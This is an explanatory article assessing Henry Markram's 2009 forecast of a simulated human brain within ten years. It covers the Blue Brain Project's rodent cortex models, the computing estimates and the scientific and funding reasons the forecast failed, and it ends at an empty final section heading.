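# Henry Markram's 2009 forecast of a simulated human brain within ten years

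## What Markram claimed in 2009 and what it would have required

In 2005 the South African neuroscientist Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain Project at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), a federal university in Switzerland. The project aimed to simulate a brain in software, starting with a tiny piece of rat brain tissue. In July 2009 Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that his team could build a simulated human brain within ten years. By 2019 Blue Brain had built models of rodent cortex but not a human brain, and it still had not built one when it closed in December 2024.

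A brain simulation is a computer model that reproduces some of the activity of all or part of a brain, at whatever level of detail its builders choose. A whole brain emulation is a simulation of an entire brain that is faithful enough to do what that brain does, including producing its behaviour. Markram's 2009 forecast is hard to interpret partly because he sometimes described the first and sometimes the second.

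Blue Brain began with the neocortical column, a cylinder of cortex that holds about 10,000 neurons in the rat. The project treated it as the cortex's repeating unit. *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008), a profile in the magazine Seed, described the column as 2 mm long and 0.5 mm across, with about 30 million connections. The data came from two-week-old rats. IBM supplied the computer, a Blue Gene machine capable of 22.8 trillion operations per second.

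The software modeled each neuron in the column in detail. It divided the neuron's branches into about 400 segments and computed the electrical state of each one, using equations for the currents that cross the cell's membrane. With ten thousand neurons, the computer had to update about 4 million segments at every step of simulated time. A point neuron model needs far less computation because it treats the whole cell as one unit with no branches.

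Nobody had measured every cell and contact in a column, so the team made what it called a reconstruction, a digital circuit built from sparse measurements, with rules to fill in the missing data. Those rules also had to predict much of the connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which. Markram thought this would get easier with time. In *The Man Who Builds Brains*, an interview for Discover magazine, he told Kushner (2010) that 5 or 10 percent of the data "starts constraining almost everything else".

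### The wording of the claim

Markram (2009) opened his TED talk, *A brain in a supercomputer*, by giving his mission as "a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". He said that four years of work on a small part of the rodent brain had produced a proof of concept, and that the team was now scaling up "to reach the human brain". Most of the talk dealt with the column and a theory of perception. Markram made the forecast in the last half minute. He hoped that his listeners were at least partly convinced "that it is not impossible to build a brain", and said, "We can do it within 10 years". He added that if the team succeeded, it would send TED a hologram to talk to the audience.

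Markram said "a brain" in his closing lines, but the BBC's report of the talk said "a human brain", as did the NZ Herald, crediting the BBC, and a later article in Scientific American. The difference matters because a rat's brain has about 200 million neurons, while a human brain has roughly 100 billion by the round figure used at the time.

The BBC's reading, that Markram meant a human brain, is still the right one. He names the human brain as the goal at the start of the talk and never replaces it with a smaller one. Ten years would also have been an oddly cautious estimate for a rat brain, since Markram had told Lehrer in 2008 that a complete one should take two years, and in February 2010 he told Kushner three. In the interview with Kushner, he also said it would be possible "to build a model of the human brain within 10 years" and that "the only limitation is funding".

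The claim was partly hedged. "Not impossible" and "can" refer to feasibility, the hologram was conditional on success, and Markram later described the claim as a vision statement. But he mentioned no shortage of money or data when he gave the date, and the condition about funding came half a year later.

Markram had been much more cautious in May 2006, when he said in a lecture that the project "may not be completed in our lifetime", according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*. He said the column alone could take up to two more years. The column ran on schedule, which seems to have changed his view of the rest of the project. "Now we just have to scale it up", he told Lehrer in the March 2008 profile, adding that computers were the obstacle.

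Markram told Lehrer that simulating a human brain would require 500 petabytes of data, about 200 times what Google's servers then stored, and $3 billion a year for electricity with existing chips. He nonetheless expected to model a complete human brain on one machine in ten years or less, provided that speed and energy efficiency kept improving. "In ten years, this computer will be talking to us", he said. IBM's *École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne builds the first biologically accurate, functional model* (2008), a brochure from that November, gave an even earlier date of 2015 for EPFL's planned functional model of the human brain. By the time of his TED forecast, Markram had been giving much the same date for over a year.

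Most of the press repeated the claim without testing it, and reports differed on what was to be simulated. The NZ Herald's first sentence said Markram was building "an artificial human cortex", which would leave out the brainstem, the cerebellum and much else. New Atlas (2009) described a functional human brain and implied that 10,000 laptops would run it, mistaking the column for the whole brain. A decade later, Ed Yong's *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), in The Atlantic, treated the claim as a forecast of a simulated human brain and reported that it had not come true.

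### What could have counted as success

Markram set no resolution criterion, a test fixed in advance that decides whether a forecast came true. Forecasters use such criteria to prevent disputes of this kind. Without one, the episode is also harder to learn from. People judge a new forecast by comparing it with a reference class, the set of similar past cases, and looking at the base rate, the share of those cases that turned out a given way. Someone weighing a new date for whole brain emulation, or for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), would like to know how often earlier dates held, which requires a clear outcome for each earlier forecast.

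The number of neurons, though the easiest test to apply, is useless for judging Markram's forecast because a simulation had passed that test four years before his talk. In an account reproduced in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich describes finishing a run in October 2005 with 100 billion simple neurons and almost a quadrillion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on a cluster of 27 processors. The Japanese research institute RIKEN (2013) later announced a run of 1.73 billion neurons on 82,944 processors, which took 40 minutes per simulated second. RIKEN's simulation connected the cells at random, and neither network was, or was meant to be, a copy of anyone's brain.

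Markram rejected neuron count as a standard. When Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM presented a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, Markram wrote an open letter to the company's chief technical officer calling the paper a "hoax" and a "scam". According to Scientific American, Modha's simulated neurons consisted only of a cell body. Markram objected to such simple neurons in a cat-scale simulation, so by his own standard the forecast of a simulated human brain required detailed neuron models.

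A stricter test would compare the simulation's activity with recordings from living tissue. The simulated column had made some progress towards passing it. Markram (2012), in an article for Scientific American, reported that a simulated electrical pulse in 2008 set off spikes that travelled between the column's layers and oscillated as they do in living brain slices, although nobody had programmed them to. The comparison is much harder for a whole human brain. Markram acknowledged in the same article that ethics limits the experiments researchers can perform on people.

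The forecast could also be judged by behaviour. Markram planned to put his simulated rat brain into a robot, and told Lehrer that giving it legs was "the only way to really know what the model is capable of". If the robot merely bumped into walls, something was wrong. His 2012 article describes a similar test for a human model, in which a simulated newborn's brain should grasp the numbers 1, 2 and 3, as very young babies do, and fail at higher ones. Either test would have worked as a resolution criterion if he had attached it to the ten-year date. The hologram would be the most demanding test, since a simulated brain that holds a conversation with an audience would be close to whole brain emulation. He probably meant the hologram as a joke, but his remark to Lehrer about a talking computer suggests that he was also partly serious.

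The fairest test, based on the opening of the talk, is whether a model of the entire human brain, built from detailed neurons, was running by July 2019, whether or not it could think or speak. Blue Brain had nothing close to this by then. Although the forecast lacked a criterion for success, it failed on every reading except the one that Izhikevich had already satisfied.

### The computing arithmetic

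Markram told the TED audience that simulating one neuron took the power of one laptop. The column needed 10,000 laptops, which was why he had gone to IBM. He did not carry the sum on to a human brain. The neurologist Steven Novella did so the next day, in a blog post for the New England Skeptical Society, the NESS's *Artificial Brain in 10 Years?* (2009). With 100 billion neurons in the brain and 10,000 in the column, the gap is

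100,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10,000,000.

A whole brain would take 10 million of Blue Brain's supercomputers, or one machine 10 million times as powerful. Novella assumed that processing power doubles every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law. At that rate, it would take 24 doublings, or 36 years, to reach a 10-million-fold increase, which points to 2045. Novella concluded that ten years "seems to be pushing it", and added that he hoped to be wrong.

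Under the same rule, ten years would have allowed 6.7 doublings, a roughly hundredfold increase. That would have taken the project from 10,000 neurons to about a million, or one for every 100,000 in a human brain.

Novella's growth rate turned out to be about right. In June 2009 the fastest machine in TOP500 (2009), a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by benchmark speed, was the American Roadrunner, at 1.105 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand teraflops). In June 2019 it was Summit, at 148.6 petaflops, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2019). The combined speed of all 500 ranked machines grew more slowly, from 22.6 petaflops (TahawulTech, 2009) to 1,560 petaflops (The Next Platform, 2019). Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that China's LineShine was the fastest machine in November 2026, at 2,198 petaflops. The figures below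 apply each growth factor to Blue Brain's 10,000 neurons.

| Growth in computing | Factor | Neurons within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 18 months for ten years | about 100 | 1 million |
| Fastest machine, June 2009 to June 2019 | 134 | 1.3 million |
| All 500 machines, June 2009 to June 2019 | 69 | 0.7 million |
| Fastest machine, June 2009 to November 2026 | 1,989 | 20 million |

The laptop figure is less reliable. Kushner's article describes Blue Brain's next computer as having 16,000 processors with about a thousand neurons on each, for a total of 16 million neurons, although the team had so far run only a single column. If that figure is right, a human brain has about 6,000 times as many neurons as the computer could simulate, rather than 10 million times as many. Closing that gap would take 13 doublings, or 19 years at Novella's rate. Ten years would yield 1.6 billion neurons,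 under 2 percent of the total.

Novella also scaled up from Blue Brain's own computer, a 22.8-teraflop Blue Gene, when faster ones already existed. Roadrunner was nearly 50 times as fast. If one column needs 22.8 teraflops, a human brain needs 228 exaflops, and Summit could have run about 65 million neurons in 2019. More money would have helped, but not nearly enough. Markram told Kushner that the computers for a human brain might cost a billion dollars. At the $2 million per rack that Kushner quotes, this would buy 125 four-rack machines like Blue Brain's. If each machine ran one column, as at the start, and computing power then grew a hundredfold, they could run 125 million neurons, fewer than a rat has.

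Some of the other assumptions make the forecast look easier to meet. The calculation assumes that simulating a human neuron takes the same computing resources as simulating a young rat's, and that the total grows in proportion to the number of cells, with nothing added for communication between them. It also assumes that the builders know what to put into the model. The assumption about speed makes the forecast look harder to meet, because a team could accept a slow simulation. Izhikevich's ran more than 4 million times slower than real time. A slow simulation needs just as much memory as a fast one, however, and it would have prevented the hologram from holding a normal conversation.

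In 2012 Markram wrote in Scientific American that petaflops were enough to simulate a rat's brain at the level of cells and that a human brain would need an exaflop machine, which he expected around 2020. He still wrote of first human brain simulations by the end of the decade, but the chart printed with the article puts the complete rodent brain in 2014 and the complete human brain in 2023, four years after the TED deadline. His estimate of one exaflop was far lower than Novella's, and less than a two-hundredth of the 228 exaflops calculated from the column and the original Blue Gene. Summit had about 15 percent of an exaflop in June 2019. LineShine has more than two exaflops, so if the 2012 estimate was sound, a computer big enough for Markram's human brain now exists.

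## What the Blue Brain Project built, 2005–2024

Simulating a human brain requires a description of the brain as well as a large enough computer. Blue Brain spent nearly two decades developing ways to produce such descriptions for parts of the rodent brain. Its models grew from 10,000 neurons in 2007 to about 10 million in 2019, but the largest was a wiring diagram, and no simulation of it was published.

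The team finished its first rat column in November 2007. One early Blue Brain run took eight hours to simulate four seconds of activity, about 7,200 times slower than real time. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, Cell, 2015) gives the fullest account of the method and describes a rebuilt and larger circuit.

### How the team made a circuit

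Markram and colleagues used slices of brain tissue, 0.3 mm thick, from the part of the cortex that handles touch on the hind limb in two-week-old male rats. They recorded from more than 14,000 neurons with fine electrodes and filled them with stain. Only 2,052 stained well enough for experts to sort them by shape, into 55 types, and the team traced 1,009 of these in three dimensions. Slicing cuts off branches, so software generated the missing ends. It then made many variants of each neuron by slightly changing the angles and lengths of its branches.

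The team then made the shapes behave electrically. They injected pulses of current into more than 3,900 neurons and found 11 patterns of firing, which combined with the shapes to give 207 types of neuron. To model one type, the researchers took a traced shape and added up to 13 kinds of ion channel, the pores that carry current across the membrane. An algorithm then searched for the channel densities that best reproduced the height, width and timing of the recorded spikes. The researchers tested each model on stimuli not used for fitting and kept about 40 percent of the models. Each model computes only the first stretch of the axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output, and treats the rest as a time delay.

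The team then had to decide how large a volume to model, because this part of the rat's cortex has no visible columns to mark where a unit ends. It widened a cylinder until the density of dendrites (a neuron's input branches) at the centre levelled off, which happened at a radius of 0.21 mm. The "repeating unit" of the cortex was therefore partly a modelling convention. Earlier counts of cell density ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, too few to account for the number of synapses in the tissue. The team counted again and found about 109,000. The new circuit had roughly 31,000 neurons, three times as many as the 2007 column, in a smaller volume.

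Wiring them was the hardest part. Reimann, King and colleagues (2015), in *An algorithm to predict the connectome of neural microcircuits*, wrote that mapping synapses by experiment was "still not a tractable task, even for small volumes of tissue". Researchers had characterised only a handful of the thousands of connection types in the cortex. The team's software instead looked for every place where one neuron's axon came close enough to another neuron to touch it, and found about 638 million. Real neurons form synapses at only a small share of such places, so the algorithm deleted about 94 percent of them in three rounds:

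1. It removed contacts at random.
2. It removed connections that had too few contacts, because connected neurons usually share several synapses.
3. It removed more connections at random, until the spacing of contacts along the axons and the chance that two neurons connect matched measurements.

About 37 million synapses remained, in 8 million connections. Nobody had observed these particular synapses. They were one plausible arrangement among many, and the team built 42 versions of the circuit to see how much the arrangement mattered.

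Each synapse also needed a strength. The circuit had 1,941 types of connection, and the team began with nine for which laboratories had published both the strength and the voltage response. The published strengths produced simulated responses that were too small, so the team raised the strengths until the responses matched the published ones. It concluded that the published strengths were about three times too low for excitatory connections and two times too low for inhibitory ones. It then applied averages of the corrected values to broad classes of connection. As a check, it compared the simulated responses with measurements for ten other connection types and found a correlation of 0.6.

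### What happened when they ran it

Markram and colleagues ran the circuit on a supercomputer with NEURON, a standard program for detailed neuron models. They also joined seven circuits into a virtual slice of 139,834 neurons. They estimated that a patch of cortex the size of a single circuit receives 184 million synapses, only a fifth of them from neurons inside the patch. The isolated circuit lacked most of its normal input, so the researchers injected current into the cell bodies to keep it active.

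The most convincing test concerned calcium, because the researchers ran the simulation before the matching experiment. Brain slices in a laboratory dish usually sit in fluid with about twice as much calcium as a living brain has. At that higher level, the simulated slice produced bursts of activity about once a second, as real slices do. When the researchers lowered the simulated calcium towards the level in a living brain, the bursts stopped and the neurons fired irregularly. They then lowered the calcium around real slices and saw the same change.

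The team also tried to reproduce findings from living animals, most of them adults, without adjusting the model to fit:

- **A flick of one whisker.** The order and variety of the neurons' responses resembled recordings from anaesthetised rats, but fewer simulated neurons reduced their firing after the flick.
- **Precisely timed triplets.** Groups of three neurons fired in repeating sequences, as in the living cortex. The sequences disappeared when the researchers lowered the calcium further.
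- **"Choristers" and "soloists".** Some neurons fired in step with the rest of the population and others ignored it, as in living animals, but the model had somewhat too many choristers.

The absence of tuning is a strength, but the matches depended on the team's choice to run all these tests close to the calcium level at which the bursts disappear.

The model did worse in other comparisons. Signals faded faster along its main dendrites than in an earlier experiment, which the team attributed to that experiment's use of adult rats, whose dendrites are thicker. The circuit did not reproduce the alternation between active and quiet states seen in living cortex. It also left out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), blood vessels, the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole regions, and plasticity, the changes in synapses that underlie learning. The tests could show that the model acted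 like tissue, but none involved behaviour, so they could not show that it did what a brain does.

The software had probably become much faster by then. The chorister test used 800 seconds of simulated activity, which would have taken more than two months at the pace of the early run.

The 2022 paper *Large-scale biophysically detailed model of somatosensory thalamocortical circuits in NetPyNE*, by other researchers, calls the circuit "groundbreaking" and cites its later use to reproduce further experiments. Blue Brain's best-known follow-up was *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link* (2017), which led to headlines about an eleven-dimensional brain. A clique is a group of neurons that are all connected to one another. Its dimension is the number of neurons minus one, so a clique of twelve has eleven dimensions, and the term does not refer to physical space. The study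 analysed the wiring of the 42 existing circuits and simulated six of them, so its main findings describe wiring that an algorithm had predicted.

### From a speck of cortex to the mouse neocortex

The project then turned to the mouse, and in 2018 it released a cell atlas with the estimated types, numbers and positions of cells in 737 regions of the mouse brain. The atlas does not include the connections between cells, so it cannot be run as a simulation.

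In *A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome*, Reimann, Gevaert and colleagues (2019) placed about 10 million neurons in a digital mouse neocortex, a large part of the brain, and linked them with 88 billion synapses. (Markram usually gives the figure as 11 million neurons.) Within each region, the team reused the method of looking for places where branches meet. That method fails for fibres between regions, because neurons traced in slices have lost their long axons.

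Reimann and colleagues combined several sets of published data to model the long-range wiring. Tracing experiments at the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gave the strength of the links between 86 regions, the layers in which the fibres end and the way each region maps onto others. The team still had to work out which regions a single axon reaches. A neuron in a region that projects to 27 others could in principle reach any of 134 million combinations. The team derived a rule from complete axons traced at the Janelia research campus in Virginia. Only one source region, in the motor cortex, had enough traced axons for a reliable estimate, and the team extended the rule from there to all the others. The rule did well on the visual cortex, which the team had not used to fit it, predicting that an axon there reaches 1.84 of six neighbouring visual areas on average, compared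 with 1.56 or 1.7 in experiments.

The figure of 88 billion synapses was an input to the model rather than a finding. The team multiplied a published synapse density by the volume of the mouse neocortex and scaled the long-range connections to reach that total. "Null model" in the paper's title means a baseline for judging future measurements, and the team wrote that the assumption that they had found all the relevant rules was "almost certainly not true".

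The team had built an anatomical model of this neocortex but had not shown it running. The 2019 paper reports that the team had placed the neurons and generated the synapses. It reports no electrical activity, and describes whole-neocortex simulations as something the model would make possible. In a 2020 interview with Mackenzie, in *The Markram Interviews Part Three*, Markram said that the wiring algorithm "allows us now to build" the first digital reconstruction of the neocortex, as if it had not yet been built. Idan Segev, a neuroscientist who worked with the project, said in a 2019 talk that the mouse cortex was complete but had become too heavy for the supercomputers in use. Another group, which included the Allen Institute, later simulated a whole mouse cortex with 9 million neurons, as described in *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations*.

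Blue Brain's largest well-documented model of the rat brain appeared in print after the project had closed. Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026) described it in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*. The model covers eight neighbouring touch regions of the young rat's cortex and contains 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Where rat data were missing, they used data from mice, from adult animals and from other parts of the cortex.

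They also compared the wiring with an electron-microscope map of real tissue, a direct test of the rule that synapses form where branches happen to meet. The rule held for excitatory neurons and one class of inhibitory neurons, but failed for two other inhibitory classes, which favour particular targets. Markram had told Mackenzie that most connections were "statistical accidents" with very few exceptions. The comparison supports him on excitatory neurons, which are the majority, but the exceptions matter because inhibitory neurons keep a circuit's activity under control. The team released a second version of the model with the targeting corrected.

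A companion paper by Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026), *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, adds the electrical properties and the simulations. Later studies can use part of the model. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* (2025) simulated about 210,000 of its 4.2 million neurons, or 5 percent, to study the brain waves that follow a touch on a whisker.

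The table compares these models with a human brain, which has 86 billion neurons by the usual modern estimate. The project used rules to generate the wiring in every model.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Simulated activity | Share of human neuron count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat column, 2007 | 10,000 | 30 million | Yes | 0.00001% |
| Rat microcircuit, 2015 | 31,000 | 37 million | Yes, and a slice of 140,000 neurons | 0.00004% |
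| Mouse neocortex, 2019 | 10 million | 88 billion | None in the 2019 paper | 0.01% |
| Rat touch cortex, 2026 | 4.2 million | 14.2 billion | Yes, including 210,000 neurons in the 2025 study | 0.005% |

The project also modeled regions outside the cortex. *Blue Brain's Scientific Milestones* lists papers on a full-scale model of CA1, a region of the rat hippocampus, and a model of a thalamus circuit that reproduces sleep rhythms. In 2022 the project published a mathematical method for generating dendrites from a few examples, because no laboratory could trace enough neurons by hand to model a whole brain.

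Much of the software is useful for work other than simulating a whole brain. BluePyOpt fits neuron models to recordings, CoreNEURON runs large circuits faster and with less memory, and Blue Brain Nexus organises the data. SONATA, developed with the Allen Institute, is a common file format for large models. All are open source.

### The end of the project and the missing mouse brain

By 2020 the human brain was no longer in the project's plans. Markram told Mackenzie that it was "not yet on the Blue Brain’s roadmap" and that simulating it would need a computer 1,000 times more powerful than the one his team was using. The goal was now a first draft of the whole mouse brain, which he expected between 2024 and 2028. A mouse brain has about 75 million neurons, according to *Connectomes*, a survey of brain-wiring databases. That is less than a thousandth of the number in a human brain.

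Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, at the start of that window. The project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* presented the closure as a success. It defined the mission as overcoming most of the major obstacles to the semi-automated reconstruction of mouse brains and parts of rat and human brains. This was a much smaller aim than the one Markram gave at TED. On the same page, the project promised a reference model of the whole mouse brain in 2024, detailed for most areas and simplified for the less studied ones.

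It is hard to establish whether that model exists. In its closing statement, the Blue Brain Project included "the whole mouse brain" among the things its algorithms could simulate. But none of the dozens of papers on its milestones list has a title that announces such a simulation, or even a finished model of the whole mouse brain. Work on the wiring was also still in progress. *Generating brain-wide connectome using synthetic axonal morphologies* (Petkantchin, Berchet and colleagues, July 2025) describes a method for growing long axons by computer and predicting where they connect across the brain. The method covered the pyramidal cells of the cortex, only one class of neuron in one part of the brain. The project evidently had many of the components of a mouse brain model, but it does not appear to have published an assembled one that outsiders could test.

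By its own count, the project produced about 300 papers and 18 million lines of code. In 2025 Markram and his wife Kamila, also a neuroscientist, launched the Open Brain Institute, a non-profit that offers Blue Brain's models and tools through online "virtual labs", according to The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*. Markram also co-founded a start-up called inait. In November 2025 the institute demonstrated the labs at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting. The half-hour session on simulation taught visitors to run and analyse microcircuits, the scale at which Blue Brain had done its most thoroughly tested work.

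## Why no human brain simulation existed by 2019

When Mackenzie asked Markram in 2020 whether he had failed, Markram said the team had "not yet completed building a complete digital brain" and blamed this largely on the slow spread of data sharing. His critics thought the problem was more fundamental. The most strongly supported explanation is that nobody had made the necessary measurements. Computers were also too slow to simulate a human brain, but that does not explain why the project also missed its target dates for rodent brains.

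Much of the record comes from *In Silico*, a documentary by Noah Hutton, who saw the TED talk and then filmed the project for ten years. Film Platform (2021) published a transcript. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac (2021), in *How Blue is the Sky?*, complains that the film centres on Markram and Hutton and gives little space to the science. The film also describes Blue Brain's first circuit as mouse tissue, when it was rat. It is valuable because it recorded Markram and his critics before the outcome was known.

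### Missing measurements

Markram told Mackenzie that he had expected the open science movement to release massive amounts of experimental data. He had hoped that neuroscientists would put their results in shared databases, using agreed labels and archiving standards, and that other laboratories would join in building the brain. By 2020 the field was "still far from a global standard".

Sharing could not supply data that nobody had collected. For the mouse neocortex, Blue Brain used published data from the Allen Institute and Janelia but still found only one source region with enough fully traced axons. Markram had anticipated the problem, telling Kushner in 2010 that the project would need "industrial-scale data" and that getting it would be "an enormous cost".

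Sebastian Seung, then a neuroscientist at MIT, thought the most serious gap was in the wiring. In a book excerpt, Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, he praised the realism of Blue Brain's neurons but pointed out that nobody had a connectome of the cortex, a map of how its neurons connect. The team instead placed synapses where branches happened to touch, following a version of Peters' rule, which holds that neurons connect through chance contact. Researchers had already found violations of the rule, and Seung expected many more. He argued that if the wiring was wrong, the simulation would be wrong too. Jeff Lichtman, who maps brain wiring at Harvard, told Hutton that nobody knew the wiring of even one cortical neuron and that he saw no "way around looking".

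Markram answered that neuroscience should look for the minimum it could "measure about the brain to reconstruct it," as he put it in Film Platform's transcript. He said in Live Science's *5 Questions for the Man Who Plans to Build a Brain* that the team would use statistical models to predict the missing data, then use simulations to test and improve the predictions. The Blue Brain Project said on its website that a complete map was not feasible, because a human brain has up to 1,000 trillion synapses and brains vary with age, sex and individual.

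The reply was reasonable, and the team's later comparison with real tissue partly supports it, since the collision rule held for excitatory neurons. But Markram's argument could support a ten-year date only if he knew roughly the minimum data a simulation needed. Eleven years after the talk, he told Mackenzie that the team needed to practise on the mouse to "work out what the minimal data is", and that far less data existed for the human brain.

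Blue Brain had neuron models but no connectome, and a connectome alone would not have been enough to fulfill the forecast. Seung's own example was the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons and a wiring diagram that researchers had already mapped. When he wrote, nobody had come close to simulating its whole nervous system, because researchers lacked good models of its neurons and the diagram did not show which synapses excite and which inhibit.

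In 2012, Kevan Martin, co-director of the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich, could not imagine anyone obtaining Blue Brain's level of detail for "more than a few regions of the rodent brain" within a decade, as Waldrop reported in *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism*. His forecast was close to what happened. Blue Brain published and ran circuits covering only a few regions, although its wiring diagram covered the whole mouse neocortex.

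### Telling a good simulation from a bad one

Around 2010 the team ran a larger simulation and saw waves of activity that nobody had programmed spread across the columns. Eilif Muller, who ran the simulations, called this an emergent property. Hutton described the run to Seung, who asked how anyone would have known if the pattern had been wrong. Hutton suggested testing whether the simulation could get a virtual rat through a maze. Seung accepted that a complete human simulation could face a Turing test, in which it would have to pass for a person in conversation. But he objected, according to Film Platform's transcript, that the project had no earlier milestones to show whether it was heading in the right direction.

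Christof Koch and Michael Buice proposed an intermediate test in 2015, in a commentary published in Cell alongside Blue Brain's circuit paper. Their "biological imitation game" adapts Turing's idea to recordings. An observer sees the responses to a given input and has to judge whether they came from the simulation or from electrodes in living tissue, as Bownds (2015) explains in a blog post on the commentary. If a trained observer cannot tell, the simulation is good enough for that kind of measurement. Under this test, builders should add a mechanism only if the observer could detect its effect.

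By this rule, much of Blue Brain's detail may have been unnecessary. Frégnac reads the commentary as showing that the circuit's fine structure was probably irrelevant to some of its main predictions. Some of the settings that controlled the network's excitability came from much simpler formulas for neurotransmitter release. Because calcium acts on that release, the calcium experiment, Blue Brain's best result, is probably weaker evidence that detailed neurons were needed. Frégnac also notes that large models with much simpler neurons produce similar travelling waves, so the waves fit Blue Brain's model but gave no reason to prefer it to a simpler one.

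Frégnac thinks that matching a circuit's spikes can be too easy a test. Different mixtures of excitatory and inhibitory input can make a neuron fire in the same pattern, so two circuits may have matching spikes but produce them differently. A neuron that inhibition is actively holding silent can also look just like one at rest to an observer who sees only spikes.

Checking took up much of the decade, although the lack of an agreed test did not stop anyone from building a larger model. Markram told Hutton in 2015 that the team had made its first reconstruction in 2008 and then refined and tested it for "seven years of validation essentially". Six of those years came after the TED talk, and the circuit the team published at the end had 31,000 neurons. Since such a small piece of cortex needed that much work, a simulated human brain had no realistic chance of being ready by 2019.

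### Building from the bottom up

Zach Mainen, a neuroscientist who had published detailed neuron simulations as a graduate student, doubted that the method could work even with better data. He compared it to repairing a broken watch, which will tell the time again if the repairer has every piece and knows how the pieces interact. He said most neuroscientists do not think they know what all the relevant pieces of a brain are, so the result could be "a bunch of parts" that "doesn't tell time". Mainen had expected the project to compare an artificial rat brain with real rats on the tasks he used in his laboratory. According to Film Platform's transcript, he found that "nobody was talking about doing that".

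Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist quoted in *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise*, thought the plan was circular. Markram wanted a simulation in which scientists could test ideas about the brain, but in her view those ideas would already have to be very advanced before anyone could build it. Koch, who had worked with Markram and considered him a "fantastic scientist", told Hutton it was "illusory" to expect an understanding of the human brain very soon, because researchers did not yet understand the brain of a roundworm.

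Markram defended the bottom-up method at a meeting of the Swiss Academy of Sciences in Bern in January 2012. He started with ion channels because they determine when a neuron fires, and wanted each level to work before moving to the next. Waldrop reports his argument that a modeler who leaves out biological detail cannot be sure that the model's behaviour has anything to do with how a brain works. Markram had also told Kushner that gamma oscillations, a fast rhythm that some theories link to consciousness, "just showed up" in the column as the team made it more realistic.

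A simulation that produces a rhythm is still far from one that performs a function. Blue Brain tried to give its simulation a body, a virtual mouse that might one day run a maze, but progress was slow. A member of the robotics group told Hutton that simulated bodies were too perfect, since a real arm bends slightly under a weight and a simulated one stays stiff unless someone works out how to make it bend. Meanwhile, according to the Atlantic article, Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo built Spaun, a model with 2.5 million simplified neurons that could do simple arithmetic and basic reasoning. Spaun does not refute the bottom-up method, because its designers did not try to copy a brain cell by cell, but it shows that a simpler approach produced behaviour sooner.

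The forecast failed because Blue Brain never assembled a complete model of the brain. Mainen's objection, which would explain why a finished simulation might not think or talk, therefore remains untested. The choice of method contributed to the failure mainly by making the job bigger, as every extra level of detail required more measurements and more computing.

### The computer

Markram's 2020 figure for a human brain was a computer 1,000 times more powerful than Blue Brain's. That multiple is close to the ratio of neurons in a human brain to those in a mouse brain, so he seems to have assumed that the existing computer could handle a whole mouse brain. He conceded to Mackenzie that larger machines existed elsewhere, but said that Moore's law was slowing and the job would take "every trick in the box".

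Insufficient computing power alone ruled out a detailed simulation of the human brain by 2019, as Novella's arithmetic had suggested the day after the talk. Even by Markram's much lower estimate, the simulation needed an exaflop machine, and none existed in June 2019.

The rodent targets show that computing power was not the only limit. By the same estimate, a petaflop-scale computer was enough to simulate a rat brain, and the fastest computer in the world had already passed one petaflop when Markram spoke at TED. Blue Brain's own machine was smaller, but even with a larger one the team could not have simulated a whole rat brain, because it had not worked out what a model of most of the brain's regions should contain.

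### Money and the ten-year promise

Markram also blamed opposition from other scientists. "Political resistance (non-scientific) to the project has indeed slowed us down considerably", he told the Atlantic in 2019. The resistance was mostly to the Human Brain Project. He launched it in 2013 to build a working model of the human brain by 2023, with a planned budget of €1.2 billion, half of it from the European Union, according to Swissinfo's *Neuroscientists count on technology evolution*. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* reports that more than 800 scientists signed an open letter criticizing its science and management in 2014, and that Markram lost his leadership role.

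The letter came five years into the ten-year forecast. By then Markram had already missed the date he gave Kushner for simulating a whole rat brain, so the dispute can explain only some of the later delay.

A stronger argument is that Markram never had the money he said he needed. He told Kushner that simulating a human brain would cost "much more" than the Human Genome Project, which cost roughly $3 billion. The Human Brain Project's planned budget was a little over half of that, and more than a hundred institutions shared it. Blue Brain's budget was small. In 2012 the board overseeing EPFL asked the Swiss parliament for 75 million francs for the project over the next four years, more than ten times its budget at the time. More money would have bought more measurements and a larger computer, but the computer still wouldn't have been fast enough by 2019, and nobody in 2009 had a practical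 way to map the wiring of a human brain, whatever the budget.

Frégnac thinks a ten-year deadline like Markram's appeals to funders because it creates urgency and lets them expect a result in their own lifetimes. It also protects the project's leader, who can later blame a missed goal on a lack of money or cooperation. In the meantime, a technical breakthrough may justify changing the goal. Funders who have spent a great deal find it hard to withdraw, so such a project is, in Frégnac's words, "doomed to succeed" whatever it delivers. Markram's explanations in 2019 and 2020 fit this account well, although he would have given much the same ones if he had sincerely expected more data and help.

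Christoph Ebell, who became executive director of the Human Brain Project, described "a feedback loop" to Scientific American in which someone in a meeting asks for a more exciting proposal, the scientists promise more, and soon everyone is repeating the promise. These incentives explain the promise's persistence better than its origin. The European competition cannot be the only source of the ten-year date, because the EU announced it in December 2009, five months after the TED talk, and Markram had given Lehrer much the same date in early 2008. But he sat on the advisory group that endorsed the competition, so he may have known in July that large grants were coming.

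### Was it a forecast at all?

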